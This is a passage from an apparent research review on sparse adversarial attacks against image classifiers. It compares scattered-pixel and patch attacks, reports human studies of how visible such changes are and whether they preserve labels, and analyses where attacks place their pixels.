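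All these attacks changed the image after it had been resized for the model, to 289×289 pixels for ALIGN and 224×224 for the others. Botocan and colleagues did this so that differences in resizing wouldn't affect the comparison. Changing the resized image also makes the attack look easier than it would be for someone who can only upload a photograph. If a program shrinks a 1,000×1,000 photograph to 224×224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 20 old ones, and the attacker has to change all of them to fully control the new pixel.

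The paper explains this choice by saying that changing one pixel of a 32×32 image changes 10.24% of it. The correct figure is 0.098%, or one pixel in 1,024. One pixel is 0.002% of a 224×224 image, so a single pixel's share is 49 times as large in the smaller image, whereas the paper's figure implies more than 5,000 times.

### Patches expose hidden weaknesses in sparse-trained networks

Networks trained on scattered attacks give a stronger example of a search missing perturbations that fool the network. The CIFAR-10 network sTRADES has 56.3% robust accuracy under the strongest known attacks with 20 scattered pixels. *Sparse-PGD* also attacked it with two 3×3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels, and its robust accuracy was only 46.7%. Since a budget of 20 scattered pixels also allows those two patches, the network's true robust accuracy at that budget is at most about 47%.

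On ImageNet-100, the gap between sAT's 61.2% under 200 scattered pixels and its 10.0% under two 10×10 patches is much larger. A single 14×14 patch leaves 14.6%. These numbers seem to show that sAT resists scattered pixels far better than patches. By the set relation, they show instead that no more than about 10% of images withstand every change to 200 pixels, and that the scattered attacks missed most of the successful ones. (This assumes that both tests used the same network. The accuracies before the attack are identical, at 86.2%.)

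Searching for patches involves far fewer possible positions than searching for scattered pixels. A 32×32 image has about 405,000 pairs of positions for two 3×3 patches, and about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. The misleading gradients of sparse-trained networks probably make the scattered search even harder. Researchers who report robustness to scattered pixels could run a patch attack with the same pixel count as an extra test that needs little computation.

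### Tokens and convolution windows

Botocan and colleagues suggest that the difference between ALIGN and the transformers comes from how each type of network processes an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares called tokens, often 16×16 pixels each, and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Scattered pixels can disturb many tokens at once. A convolutional network slides a small window across the image, and a patch can fill that window. ALIGN's windows are 3×3, and the patch attack on ALIGN improved more when the patch grew from 2×2 to 3×3 than when it grew from 3×3 to 4×4.

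Their own results fit this explanation poorly. ResNet-50 and VAN are also convolutional, and scattered pixels did best on both. Botocan and colleagues attribute VAN's resistance to patches to the gaps in its convolution windows, but ResNet-50 has ordinary windows. AltCLIP is a transformer, yet the patch did slightly better on it at 16 pixels. The researchers also say that scattered pixels succeed on transformers because they touch more tokens, but that patches beat rows because they change more within one token. Both effects may exist, but together they could explain almost any ranking.

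Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Patch-Fool*, comparing ResNets with DeiTs, a family of transformers that cut each image into 196 tokens of 16×16 pixels. Their attack could change 0.5% of the image, about the area of one token, and they varied how many token-sized squares it could spread the changes over. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Squares the attack may use | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
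|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Spreading the changes hurt the convolutional network more than the transformer, which suggests that touching many tokens is not what makes scattered pixels effective. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 0.2%, while DeiT-S stopped losing accuracy at around 16 squares. With a tenth of the budget, spreading the changes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.0% to as little as 38.5%, while DeiT-S stayed between 65% and 69%.

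Part of the pattern comes from imperfect searches. An attack that may use all 196 squares can do anything that an attack limited to 16 can, so DeiT-S's rise from 1.4% to 3.6% must be a failure of the search. The 24.0% for ResNet-50 is also too high, since Croce and Hein tried patches of the same size at many more positions and left a normally trained ResNet-50 with 1.2% and DeiT-S with 0.0%.

That stronger attack also weakens a common claim about transformers. Fu and colleagues concluded that transformers are more vulnerable to patches than convolutional networks, based on gaps such as 6.3% versus 24.0% for a single patch. Under Croce and Hein's attack, the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 almost disappears. XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, was the most robust of their three normally trained networks, at 4.1%.

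The ranking also depends on how strongly the attack may change each pixel. Fu and colleagues limited how much the attack could change each colour value within a single patch. At a limit of 8/255, the transformer DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. A transformer may look safer under a weak patch and less safe under a strong one, although a better search might change the second comparison.

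Another difference between the two types of network is that a patch's alignment with the tokens can matter for a transformer. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes an earlier finding that moving a finished patch by a single pixel, so that it no longer lines up with a token, can sharply reduce its success. But when Croce and Hein optimised new patches centred on the corners where four tokens meet, these fooled DeiT-S on every image, as the aligned patches did. Misalignment therefore hinders attackers who print a patch and can't control where it lands, but not those who can design it for its exact position.

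L∞-trained networks are a better test of the token explanation because patches don't reduce their accuracy to nearly zero. An L∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 14.5% accuracy under Croce and Hein's 256-pixel patches. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, two other L∞-trained ResNet-50s fell below that accuracy with between 20 and 50 scattered pixels. An L∞-trained XCiT in both papers kept 18.7% under the patches and fell to that level with between 50 and 100 scattered pixels. Scattering the pixels thus reduces the number the attacker needs more on the ResNets than on the transformer, which is the opposite of what the token explanation predicts.

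It's still unclear why ALIGN is so vulnerable to small patches. It differs from ResNet-50 in its design, training data, input size and method of classification. A useful experiment would be to train several networks on the same data, changing only the size of the convolution windows or tokens, and attack each with patches of many sizes.

### Does robustness to one form predict robustness to the other?

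In principle, a classifier that withstands every change to any 256 pixels also withstands every 16×16 patch, but one that withstands every such patch may still fail when a few scattered pixels change. Suppose a program cuts a 224×224 image into 49 tiles of 32×32 pixels, classifies each tile separately and takes a majority vote. A 16×16 patch can touch at most four tiles, so it can't overturn a clear majority. But if changing one pixel is enough to flip a tile, 25 scattered pixels can flip 25 tiles and change the result.

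In practice, the two kinds of robustness are loosely correlated. Croce and Hein tested seven ImageNet networks, trained against dense attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255, on 1,000 images each. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Network | L∞, 4/255 | 100 scattered pixels | 16×16 patch | 2-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 5.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.2% | 5.1% | 16.4% | 19.7% |
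| ResNet-50, retrained | 36.7% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 44.0% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| XCiT-S | 41.7% | 20.8% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| DeiT-S | 35.6% | 24.5% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Across the seven networks, accuracy under scattered-pixel attacks correlates strongly with accuracy under patch attacks (0.82). The correlation is about 0.4 between scattered pixels and frames, and about 0.2 between patches and frames. These estimates are imprecise because there are only seven networks, and three are versions of ResNet-50. Accuracy under dense L∞ attacks is a poor guide to accuracy under scattered-pixel attacks. DeiT-S, for example, has the lowest accuracy under dense attacks and the highest under scattered pixels.

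The two ResNet-50s that Croce and Hein trained themselves allow a closer comparison, because one is a modified version with two features from newer designs. Its first layer processes the image in separate squares, as a transformer does, and its later convolutions process each channel separately. These changes raised robust accuracy from 6.6% to 14.5% under scattered pixels, but by less than one percentage point under patches, and they lowered it under frames. So a network's design can change its resistance to scattered pixels without improving its resistance to patches much.

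The results in the scattered column also depend on the search method. Croce and Hein used Sparse-RS with up to 50,000 tries, which left XCiT-S with 20.8% accuracy. On different images, GRS leaves XCiT-S with 14.5% and L∞-trained ResNet-50s with about 3%, so XCiT-S's lead over them is smaller than the table suggests.

Training on scattered attacks gives partial protection against patches. Under a single 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, a normally trained network keeps 1.7% accuracy, one trained on scattered attacks with sTRADES keeps 26.7%, and one trained on 5×5 patches keeps 55.9%. Under two 10×10 patches on ImageNet-100, a normally trained network keeps 4.0%, one trained on scattered attacks with sAT keeps 10.0%, and one trained on patches keeps 35.8%.

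Robustness also depends on the shape of the region. When the attack could instead change one full row of 224 pixels, sAT kept 65.8% accuracy, although the row has more pixels than the two patches together. A normally trained network kept only 5.2% under the same attack. Protection against one contiguous shape is therefore weak evidence of protection against another, even with a similar number of pixels.

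## Can people see sparse changes, and do the changes leave the true label intact?

People can often see the pixels that a sparse attack changes, but they usually still recognise the image. Changing only a few pixels doesn't guarantee that the change is hard to see or that the correct label stays the same. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, changing about 25 well-chosen pixels can turn one digit into another.

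### What "imperceptible" can mean

Papers on adversarial examples often call a change imperceptible without specifying which of three things this means: that nobody can see the change, that people who see it take it for dust or camera noise, or that it leaves the correct label as it was. A white speck in a blue sky is easy to see, but it looks harmless and doesn't affect the label. A pen stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 also looks harmless to someone who never saw the original, but it changes the correct label.

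The L0 distance ignores how large each change is, what colour it has and where it falls. An attacker allowed to change 20 pixels could darken 20 pixels of grass by one brightness step or draw a white line across a black background. Two images can also look alike even when their L0 distance is very large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two examples in which slightly shifting and rotating a 32×32 photograph changes at least 3,010 of its 3,072 features. The L1, L2 and L∞ distances also ignore position. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that they treat all pixels alike, although people rely more on some, such as those that form edges.

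Most claims about whether people can see sparse attacks are researchers' own impressions of a few example images. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* describes SparseFool's sparsest changes as invisible or easy to ignore, and changes to more pixels as increasingly noticeable. Fu and colleagues compare their scattered changes to impulse noise (isolated pixels with extreme values) and their patches to the marks of a damaged sensor. This comparison supports the claim that such changes look harmless, but it doesn't show that they are invisible.

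### Hiding changes in texture

Croce and Hein use three altered versions of one photograph to illustrate that the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how visible the changes are. In the first, their attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels (about 20 in an image of 50,176 pixels), with no limit on the size of each change, and the altered pixels are plainly visible. The other two each have changes to 2.7% of the pixels (about 1,350 in an image of that size). Those changes are clearly visible when the same size limit applies everywhere, but hardly visible when the limit depends on the surrounding texture.

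They call this texture-dependent limit the σ-map. For each colour value x of a pixel, the attack calculates two standard deviations. One, σ_h, covers the pixel and its neighbours to the left and right, and the other, σ_v, covers the pixel and its neighbours above and below. The attack then takes

σ = √min(σ_h, σ_v)

and may replace x with any valid value of the form

(1 + λσ)·x, where λ lies between −κ and κ.

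The constant κ sets the overall strength, and Croce and Hein use 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, its left and right neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6, and the values vary more vertically. Then σ is about 0.3, and the pixel can change by about 0.06, or 15 brightness steps. If the neighbours differ from the pixel by one brightness step, it can change by about three steps. In a uniform area it can't change at all.

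Taking the smaller of the two standard deviations protects vertical and horizontal edges. Along the vertical edge of a door, brightness varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so σ is close to zero. A changed pixel would be easy to spot there because it would break the line. Diagonal edges aren't protected, because brightness varies in both directions. A pixel's three colour channels also share the same λ, so the change mostly makes the pixel brighter or darker and keeps its hue roughly the same.

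These limits make the attack much weaker. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, changing ten pixels without a size limit left robust accuracy at 2.2%. With 100 pixels and the σ-map, the stronger of two attacks left it at 27.6% and the weaker at 52.4%. The weaker attack usually changes only a few of the 100 pixels it is allowed, which makes its changes even harder to spot. L∞ training raised robust accuracy against the stronger attack from 27.6% to 50.4%, which makes sense because the σ-map keeps changes small.

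### Fewer pixels or smaller changes

An attacker can also make each change smaller and compensate by changing more pixels. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured this trade-off on an ImageNet classifier that takes 299×299 images. The attack changes one or a few more pixels at a time, recalculating the gradient after each step, until the prediction flips. It then undoes any changes it doesn't need.

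| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Median pixels changed | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 41 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.53% |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 1.25% |

Reducing the limit on each pixel's change from 255 to 100 requires changing only 14 more pixels, while reducing it from 10 to 2.5 requires changing about 900 more. GreedyFool also uses a learned map of where changes are easy to notice. One network learns where to add noise to photographs so that a second network can't distinguish the noisy photographs from clean ones. GreedyFool then avoids the 30% of pixels where, according to the map, changes would be most noticeable.

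*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) limits both the number and the size of the changes. On the same type of classifier, SAIF succeeded on 89% of images by changing 1,000 of the 268,203 features (0.37%), each by at most 10 brightness steps. With no size limit, changing 100 features (0.04%) was enough for every image. Imtiaz and colleagues concede that the changes are slightly noticeable in smooth areas, such as a beige couch in one of their examples. Neither GreedyFool nor SAIF includes a test on people, so these figures show the trade-off between the number and size of changes but not how many people would notice them.

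### What people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change one brightness step at a time until it was just noticeable. The researchers varied how many colour values changed, which colours changed and where.

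If people judged changes by any of the Lp distances, two changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same strength. In two comparisons, each with 288 changed values, they did not:

| Photograph | Change to 288 values | Median strength when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red only, scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red only, around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red only, 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
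| Panda | All three colours, 96 scattered pixels | 31 |

Changes around the eyes were noticeable at little more than half the strength of scattered ones. Changing fewer pixels can also be more noticeable. In the panda image, people noticed 96 fully changed pixels at a lower strength than 288 pixels with only their red values changed. They also noticed a change to a central square at an average strength of 6.5, but the same kind of change to the whole image only at 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur.

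None of the other measures tested matched human judgement either, including structural similarity, a common measure of image quality. The L3 distance, which lies between L2 and L∞, came closest but still varied considerably.

Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at the maximum of 128 steps. One-pixel attacks may still be visible, since they can change all three colours, and by up to 255 steps. On the other hand, participants had seen the original photograph and watched the change grow, which made noticing easier than it would be in practice. The study shows that L0 is a poor measure of visibility, but it doesn't show how visible real sparse attacks are, because its adversarial changes were dense and its sparse changes were at random or hand-picked positions.

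A stricter test measures whether people can detect a change more accurately than by guessing. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 people saw pairs of images for a tenth of a second each. Their accuracy at detecting small changes designed to disrupt responses in the visual cortex was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether individual images contained dense changes of 1/255 to 8/255. Nobody seems to have run such a test on current sparse attacks like GRS or σ-zero.

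Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) instead asked people during the attack itself. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, participants repeatedly picked the candidate images that looked most like the original, and the attack generated new candidates from those. About ten questions were enough to find an image that fooled the classifier. Participants' choices were fairly consistent with one another, but could differ from a ranking by L1 distance.

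### Do people still recognise the image?

Sharif and colleagues tested whether changes to an image affect the label people give it. Each of their 399 participants labeled 25 images, choosing one of ten labels for each. Some participants saw unaltered images, others saw images from an ordinary attack on a network, and the rest saw images that the researchers altered to mislead people as well.

The L0 test had 201 participants and used 75 MNIST digits and the L∞-trained network by Madry and colleagues. An older gradient attack, JSMA, fooled the network on 68 digits by changing an average of about 38 pixels per digit. A member of the team also edited the digits by hand, with live feedback from the network, trying to mislead both the network and people while changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed about 35 pixels on average.

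| Distance | Images | Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 4.5–4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

(The percentages show how often participants chose the correct label.)

People read digits altered by the ordinary sparse attack as well as they read unaltered ones. The hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels but left almost no digit readable as the original, and participants were nearly as confident in their answers (4.2 out of 5). The L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, therefore can't distinguish changes that keep the true label from changes that replace it.

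The dense results apply only to large changes. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. JSMA, the L0 attack, changed far more pixels than necessary, since Schott and colleagues fooled the same network by changing a median of four. Newer L0 attacks probably leave digits at least as readable as JSMA did.

The study doesn't show whether people noticed the changes. Participants never saw an original next to its altered version, and nobody asked them whether an image looked tampered with. Someone can correctly read a 7 with 38 stray pixels and still suspect that someone had altered the image.

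### Twenty-five pixels that turn one digit into another

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the perturbation budget alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) challenge this assumption by looking for small changes that alter the digit people see but not the classifier's prediction.

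To alter an 8, for example, their method collects the training images of all other digits and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them. It then finds the image, say a 3, that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It marks the pixels whose brightness differs by more than half the full range, groups them into clusters, and applies different combinations of clusters to the 8. One cluster may open the left side of the 8, which is essential to making it a 3, while another only lengthens the bottom of the 3. An image generator is used to score how much each result looks like the intended digit. Leaving out unnecessary clusters cuts the number of changed pixels by about half.

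The researchers made 100 altered digits this way and showed them to 40 evaluators, mixed with unaltered digits and digits with dense changes. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. These successful edits changed a median of 25 pixels, or 3.2% of the image. All evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

At least 28 of the 100 digits therefore became a different digit through a change to 25 pixels or fewer. A classifier that always agreed with the evaluators would change its answer on those 28. An ordinary robustness test would count each change as a failure, so the classifier's robust accuracy at 25 pixels would be at most 72%, even though it made no mistakes. On the 75 digits that Sharif and colleagues edited more heavily by hand, its robust accuracy would be zero, because most participants misread each one.

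Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether six classifiers gave the 55 successful edits their new labels. The table compares the results with each classifier's robust accuracy against an attack that could change 25 pixels.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with people on the altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| L∞-trained | 0% | 56% |
| L2-trained | 40% | 27% |
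| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 45% | 38% |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 47% |

(ABS is the classifier by Schott and colleagues that models each digit separately, and Binary ABS also rounds the pixels to black or white.)

The undefended network is the easiest to fool with 25 pixels, but it recognises the new digit most often. The defended classifiers all keep the old label more often. Among them, those with higher robust accuracy don't consistently agree with people less. Binary ABS is the most robust, but it agrees with people more often than two less robust classifiers do. The L∞-trained network has no robustness at 25 pixels, yet it misses almost half of the new labels. With only 55 digits, each one counts for nearly two percentage points.

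A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because it changes only the training limit. The researchers trained the same type of network against L1 attacks with limits of 5, 10 and 15. Robust accuracy at 25 pixels rose from 41% to 59% and then 65%, while agreement with people on the altered digits fell. The 65% is close to the 72% that a perfect classifier could reach, although a stronger attack might lower that accuracy.

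### How a classifier becomes too insensitive

In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. If a classifier labels the 3 correctly and keeps that label under any change of up to 25 pixels, it must also label the 5 as a 3. Lowering the limit to 15 pixels avoids this error but excludes some harmless changes, such as moving the 3 slightly to one side, which can easily change more than 20 pixels. No limit would include every harmless change to this digit and exclude every change that alters its label.

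Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that fully solves this problem is as hard as classifying images perfectly. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. One example of each digit would then be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the correct label.

Ordinary tests don't reveal this excessive insensitivity because the data contain too few borderline cases. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a 3 that would become a 5 if 20 pixels changed may have no 5 near it in the dataset. A classifier can then label every image close to that 3 as a 3 without losing test accuracy.

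It can also rely on features that predict the label in the dataset but don't define it. In the paper's simplest model, one feature determines the true label, and a second matches it almost always in the cleaned-up training data but only slightly more often than chance in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands dense changes of up to 0.99, but changing the first by little more than 0.5 alters the true label. A sparse attacker could flip the second feature, unless the data contained many copies of it and the classifier used their majority value. Even then, changing only the first feature would alter the true label.

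Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem in the paper's tests with dense changes, but the labels from networks trained this way still matched people's less often than those from an undefended network. Formal proofs don't avoid the problem, because they show only that the prediction stays the same. One network was guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate for L∞ changes of up to 0.4. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

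Robust training can make networks more like people in some respects. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) generated pairs of images that a network represents the same way internally and asked people whether they looked alike. In one CIFAR-10 test, people's choices matched an L2-trained ResNet-18 in 96% of cases and a normally trained one in 0.2%. For another L2-trained network, the figure was only 39%. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction with such findings, because their results concern a network's final answers under small changes, not its internal representations.

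It is less clear how far the objection applies to photographs. Its proponents argue that it affects any dataset with small objects, because a small change can cover the object. An attacker limited to 20 pixels could do this only if the object, or the detail that decides its label, fit within those pixels. That is probably rare when the main subject fills much of the picture, but the human studies of L0 changes covered only digits.

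### When no person checks the input

Researchers who try to hide changes all assume that someone might look at the image. Sen and colleagues call this person an inspector, who removes suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier. Sharif and colleagues note that airport staff can stop a person in an obvious disguise even if the disguise fools the face-recognition system. If software processes uploaded images automatically, a bright green pixel in the sky doesn't hinder the attacker. The broad definition that Tramèr and colleagues quote includes visible changes, because it requires only that an attacker intentionally designed the input to make the model give an incorrect output.

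The essay *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* goes further, arguing that an attacker doesn't need small changes and can just try ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Printed patches are another attack that isn't designed to be invisible. But the true label matters even when no person sees the image, because if an attacker's edit turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is correct.

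Software can also detect changes to images, but not always the same ones people see. Dong and colleagues tested a detector built to find data hidden in images. It flagged 99.4% of images with dense changes of one brightness step, but only 74.4% of those altered by SparseFool, whose changes they describe as obvious to a person. It flagged 61.5% of those altered by GreedyFool without a size limit.

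A neural network trained to recognise attacked images detected sparse changes more accurately when the changes were larger. It was 94.0% accurate on GreedyFool's images without a size limit, 67.9% accurate when each value could change by at most 10 brightness steps, and no better than guessing when the limit was 2.5. At the limit of 10, its accuracy was 75.4% when GreedyFool did not use its map of noticeable areas. Using the map made the attack harder to detect, but raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5.

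## Where do sparse attacks place their pixels, and what does that say about the classifier?

Sparse attacks succeed more often on the main object in a photograph than on its background, and a change that works at one pixel also works at a neighbouring pixel about a third of the time. But neither finding shows which pixels the classifier normally uses, because many different sets of pixels can flip the same prediction and an attack finds only the one its search happens to reach.

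### Heads, wings and antlers

In the best-known description of placement, *SparseFool* (Modas et al.) reports that the attack's changes to ImageNet photographs of animals gather around important areas such as the head. The paper found no consistent preference for eyes, ears or noses, and in many images the changes also spread elsewhere. Attacks on three networks all changed pixels around the important areas, but the pattern differed for each network. On CIFAR-10, some changes seemed to depict parts of the wrong class. Those that caused a bird to be classified as a plane resembled wings or a tail, and those that caused an image to be classified as a deer resembled antlers.

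These are visual impressions, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* calls the link between pixel location and image features "qualitative". If an animal fills the middle of a photograph, many randomly placed pixels will also land on or near it. A viewer who knows that the new label is "deer" may see antlers in any small group of pixels above a head. In a stricter test, researchers would compare the percentage of changed pixels that fall on the animal with the percentage of the image it covers, and people would try to guess the new label from the changes alone.

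The paper's random baseline picks as many features as SparseFool typically changes and randomly sets each to 0 or 255. This flipped 9.6% to 18.2% of predictions on four ImageNet networks, while SparseFool flipped every prediction. Because the baseline randomizes both the positions and the values, the gap doesn't show how much the positions contribute to SparseFool's success.

Changes made for one network sometimes fooled another, which Modas and his coauthors took as a sign that SparseFool exploits information the networks share. The table compares these transfer rates with the random baseline, which helps to assess that claim.

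| Network tested | Random changes | Changes made for another network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 25.3% (from ResNet-101), 28.2% (from DenseNet-161) |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% (from VGG-16), 17.5% (from DenseNet-161) |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% (from VGG-16), 12.1% (from ResNet-101) |

In three of the six cases, changes made for another network fooled the tested network less often than random changes did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random changes always use extreme values and cover as many pixels as SparseFool needs on the tested network, which is 0.29% for DenseNet-161 and 0.18% for VGG-16. Even so, the transfer rates are only weak evidence that different networks share the same vulnerable pixels.

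SparseFool's search method also affects which pixels it changes. In each round, it uses an L2 attack to find a nearby point on the boundary between two labels, treats the boundary there as flat, and changes the features with the largest weights first. It therefore picks pixels with large gradients at that point, which are not necessarily the pixels where a large change would most affect the classifier's output.

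### An overlap score that rewards changing more pixels

Imtiaz and colleagues replaced visual impressions with a number. ImageNet includes hand-drawn boxes around the main objects, and the score measures how well the changed positions overlap with the box:

changed positions inside the box / (all positions in the box + changed positions outside it).

The SAIF attack scored 0.126 when any wrong label counted as a success and 0.118 when it had to produce a chosen label. SparseFool, GreedyFool and TSAA, which uses a generator network, scored between 0.001 and 0.006.

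The score depends heavily on how many pixels an attack changes, so 0.126 should not be read as the share of changes that fall inside the box. Suppose the box contains 20,000 of an image's 89,401 pixels. An attack that changes 200 pixels, all inside the box, scores 0.010. An attack that changes 2,000 pixels, with only half inside the box, scores 0.048. Changing 2,000 pixels at random would score about 0.021, twice the score of the attack that placed all 200 pixels inside the box.

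All the attacks had the same limit on the number of changes, but they didn't necessarily reach it. SAIF's lead may therefore come partly or wholly from making more changes. The study gives no score for random placement, which would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance.

Imtiaz and colleagues also attacked the same photographs with different target labels. Judging by eye, they found that attacks that changed the label from one animal to another mostly altered pixels on the face, while attacks that changed it from an animal to an object usually altered pixels on the body. If this holds up, placement depends on the original and target labels as well as on the photograph.

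Some attacks use rules to hide their changes, such as Croce and Hein's σ-map and GreedyFool's learned map, and these rules directly influence which pixels the attacks choose. Fur has more texture than sky and hides changes better, so an attack with such a rule could favour an animal over the sky behind it even if the classifier were equally sensitive everywhere.

Descriptions of the same attack can also differ. Imtiaz and colleagues describe TSAA's changes as typically contiguous. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024) describes them as dispersed, and says that its own attack instead concentrates changes in regions relevant to the label. Both descriptions of TSAA could be accurate if it changes small clusters scattered over the image. Either way, two attacks on the same networks can leave very different patterns, so the pattern doesn't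 depend on the classifier alone.

### One-pixel attacks on objects and backgrounds

Restricting an attack to one region gives better evidence than looking at where an unrestricted attack places its pixels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated the main object from the background in 500 CIFAR-10 images for each of three normally trained networks. They then used differential evolution to search for a single pixel that could change the prediction.

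| Network | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

Attacks on the object succeeded about twice as often as attacks on the background, and almost as often as attacks on the whole image. Attacks on the object also succeeded more often than attacks on the background on ImageNet, though the numbers were small. Out of 420 photographs, changing a single object pixel flipped a ResNet-50's prediction on 13, and changing a single background pixel flipped it on four.

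The VGG-16 figures also show that images one pixel can flip often have vulnerable pixels in both regions. If every search found a vulnerable pixel whenever one existed, the whole-image attack would succeed exactly when at least one of the two restricted attacks did. Then 41.6 + 18.2 − 43.4 = 16.4% of the images would have a vulnerable pixel in both regions, which is almost two fifths of the images that one pixel can flip.

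Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the object containing more of the meaningful information. However, they didn't match the regions by size, and a larger region gives the attack more pixels to choose from. A simple control would be to attack random sets of pixels as large as each object.

The search may also contribute to the gap when the attack changes several pixels. It samples positions across the whole image and discards any change outside the permitted region, so a five-pixel attack may change fewer than five pixels. On VGG-16, three-pixel background attacks succeeded on 51.4% of images but five-pixel ones on only 48.2%, which wouldn't happen with a perfect search.

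A second set of results comes from running nine searches per image, one for each wrong label, and counting the image as flipped if any search succeeded. With five pixels, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 66.8% in the background and from 79.0% to 90.6% on the object, so the extra searches narrowed the gap. With one pixel, they added only about one or two percentage points in either region. The one-pixel gap is therefore probably not due to the search missing attacks that would have worked, though region size could still explain part of it.

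### Moving a successful change

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 images and applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels or to a random pixel in the image.

| Network | Successful attacks | Same change, adjacent pixel | Same change, random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
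| LeNet | 2,934 | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 1,638 | 31.3% | 3.1% |

Unlike the others, this study has a random baseline, and position clearly matters. The baseline also lets us estimate how many pixels are vulnerable. A success rate of 4.9% at random positions means the change works at about 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels on average, and 3.1% means about 32. These averages cover only images whose classification one pixel can change, and a few very fragile images may account for much of them. The true number of vulnerable pixels is higher, because other colours may work where this one fails.

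Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable part of the image is a receptive field, the small area that a neuron responds to, rather than a single pixel. This makes sense for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, so moving a change by one pixel mostly shifts its effect on the first layer by one position. But neighbouring pixels also usually belong to the same object and have similar colours, which could produce the same result even if the filters played no role. Moving the change by two, four and eight pixels would help distinguish the two explanations.

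They also ran 1,000 one-pixel attacks on the ResNet and compared the 318 that succeeded with the 682 that failed. The successful changes clustered near the centre of the image, while the failed ones tended to lie farther out. The same search produced both groups, so a general bias towards the centre in the search can't explain the difference, though the groups contain different images. Since CIFAR-10 objects are usually near the centre, the result is consistent with objects being more vulnerable than backgrounds.

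Vargas and Su traced the effects of pixel changes through the layers of the network to see why some changes fail. In successful attacks, the effect of one pixel spread through the layers, and in one example it influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But failed changes often spread just as strongly. One had a similar effect on the last layer but lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. A pixel can therefore have a large effect inside the network without much effect on the label.

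### What a large gradient says about a pixel

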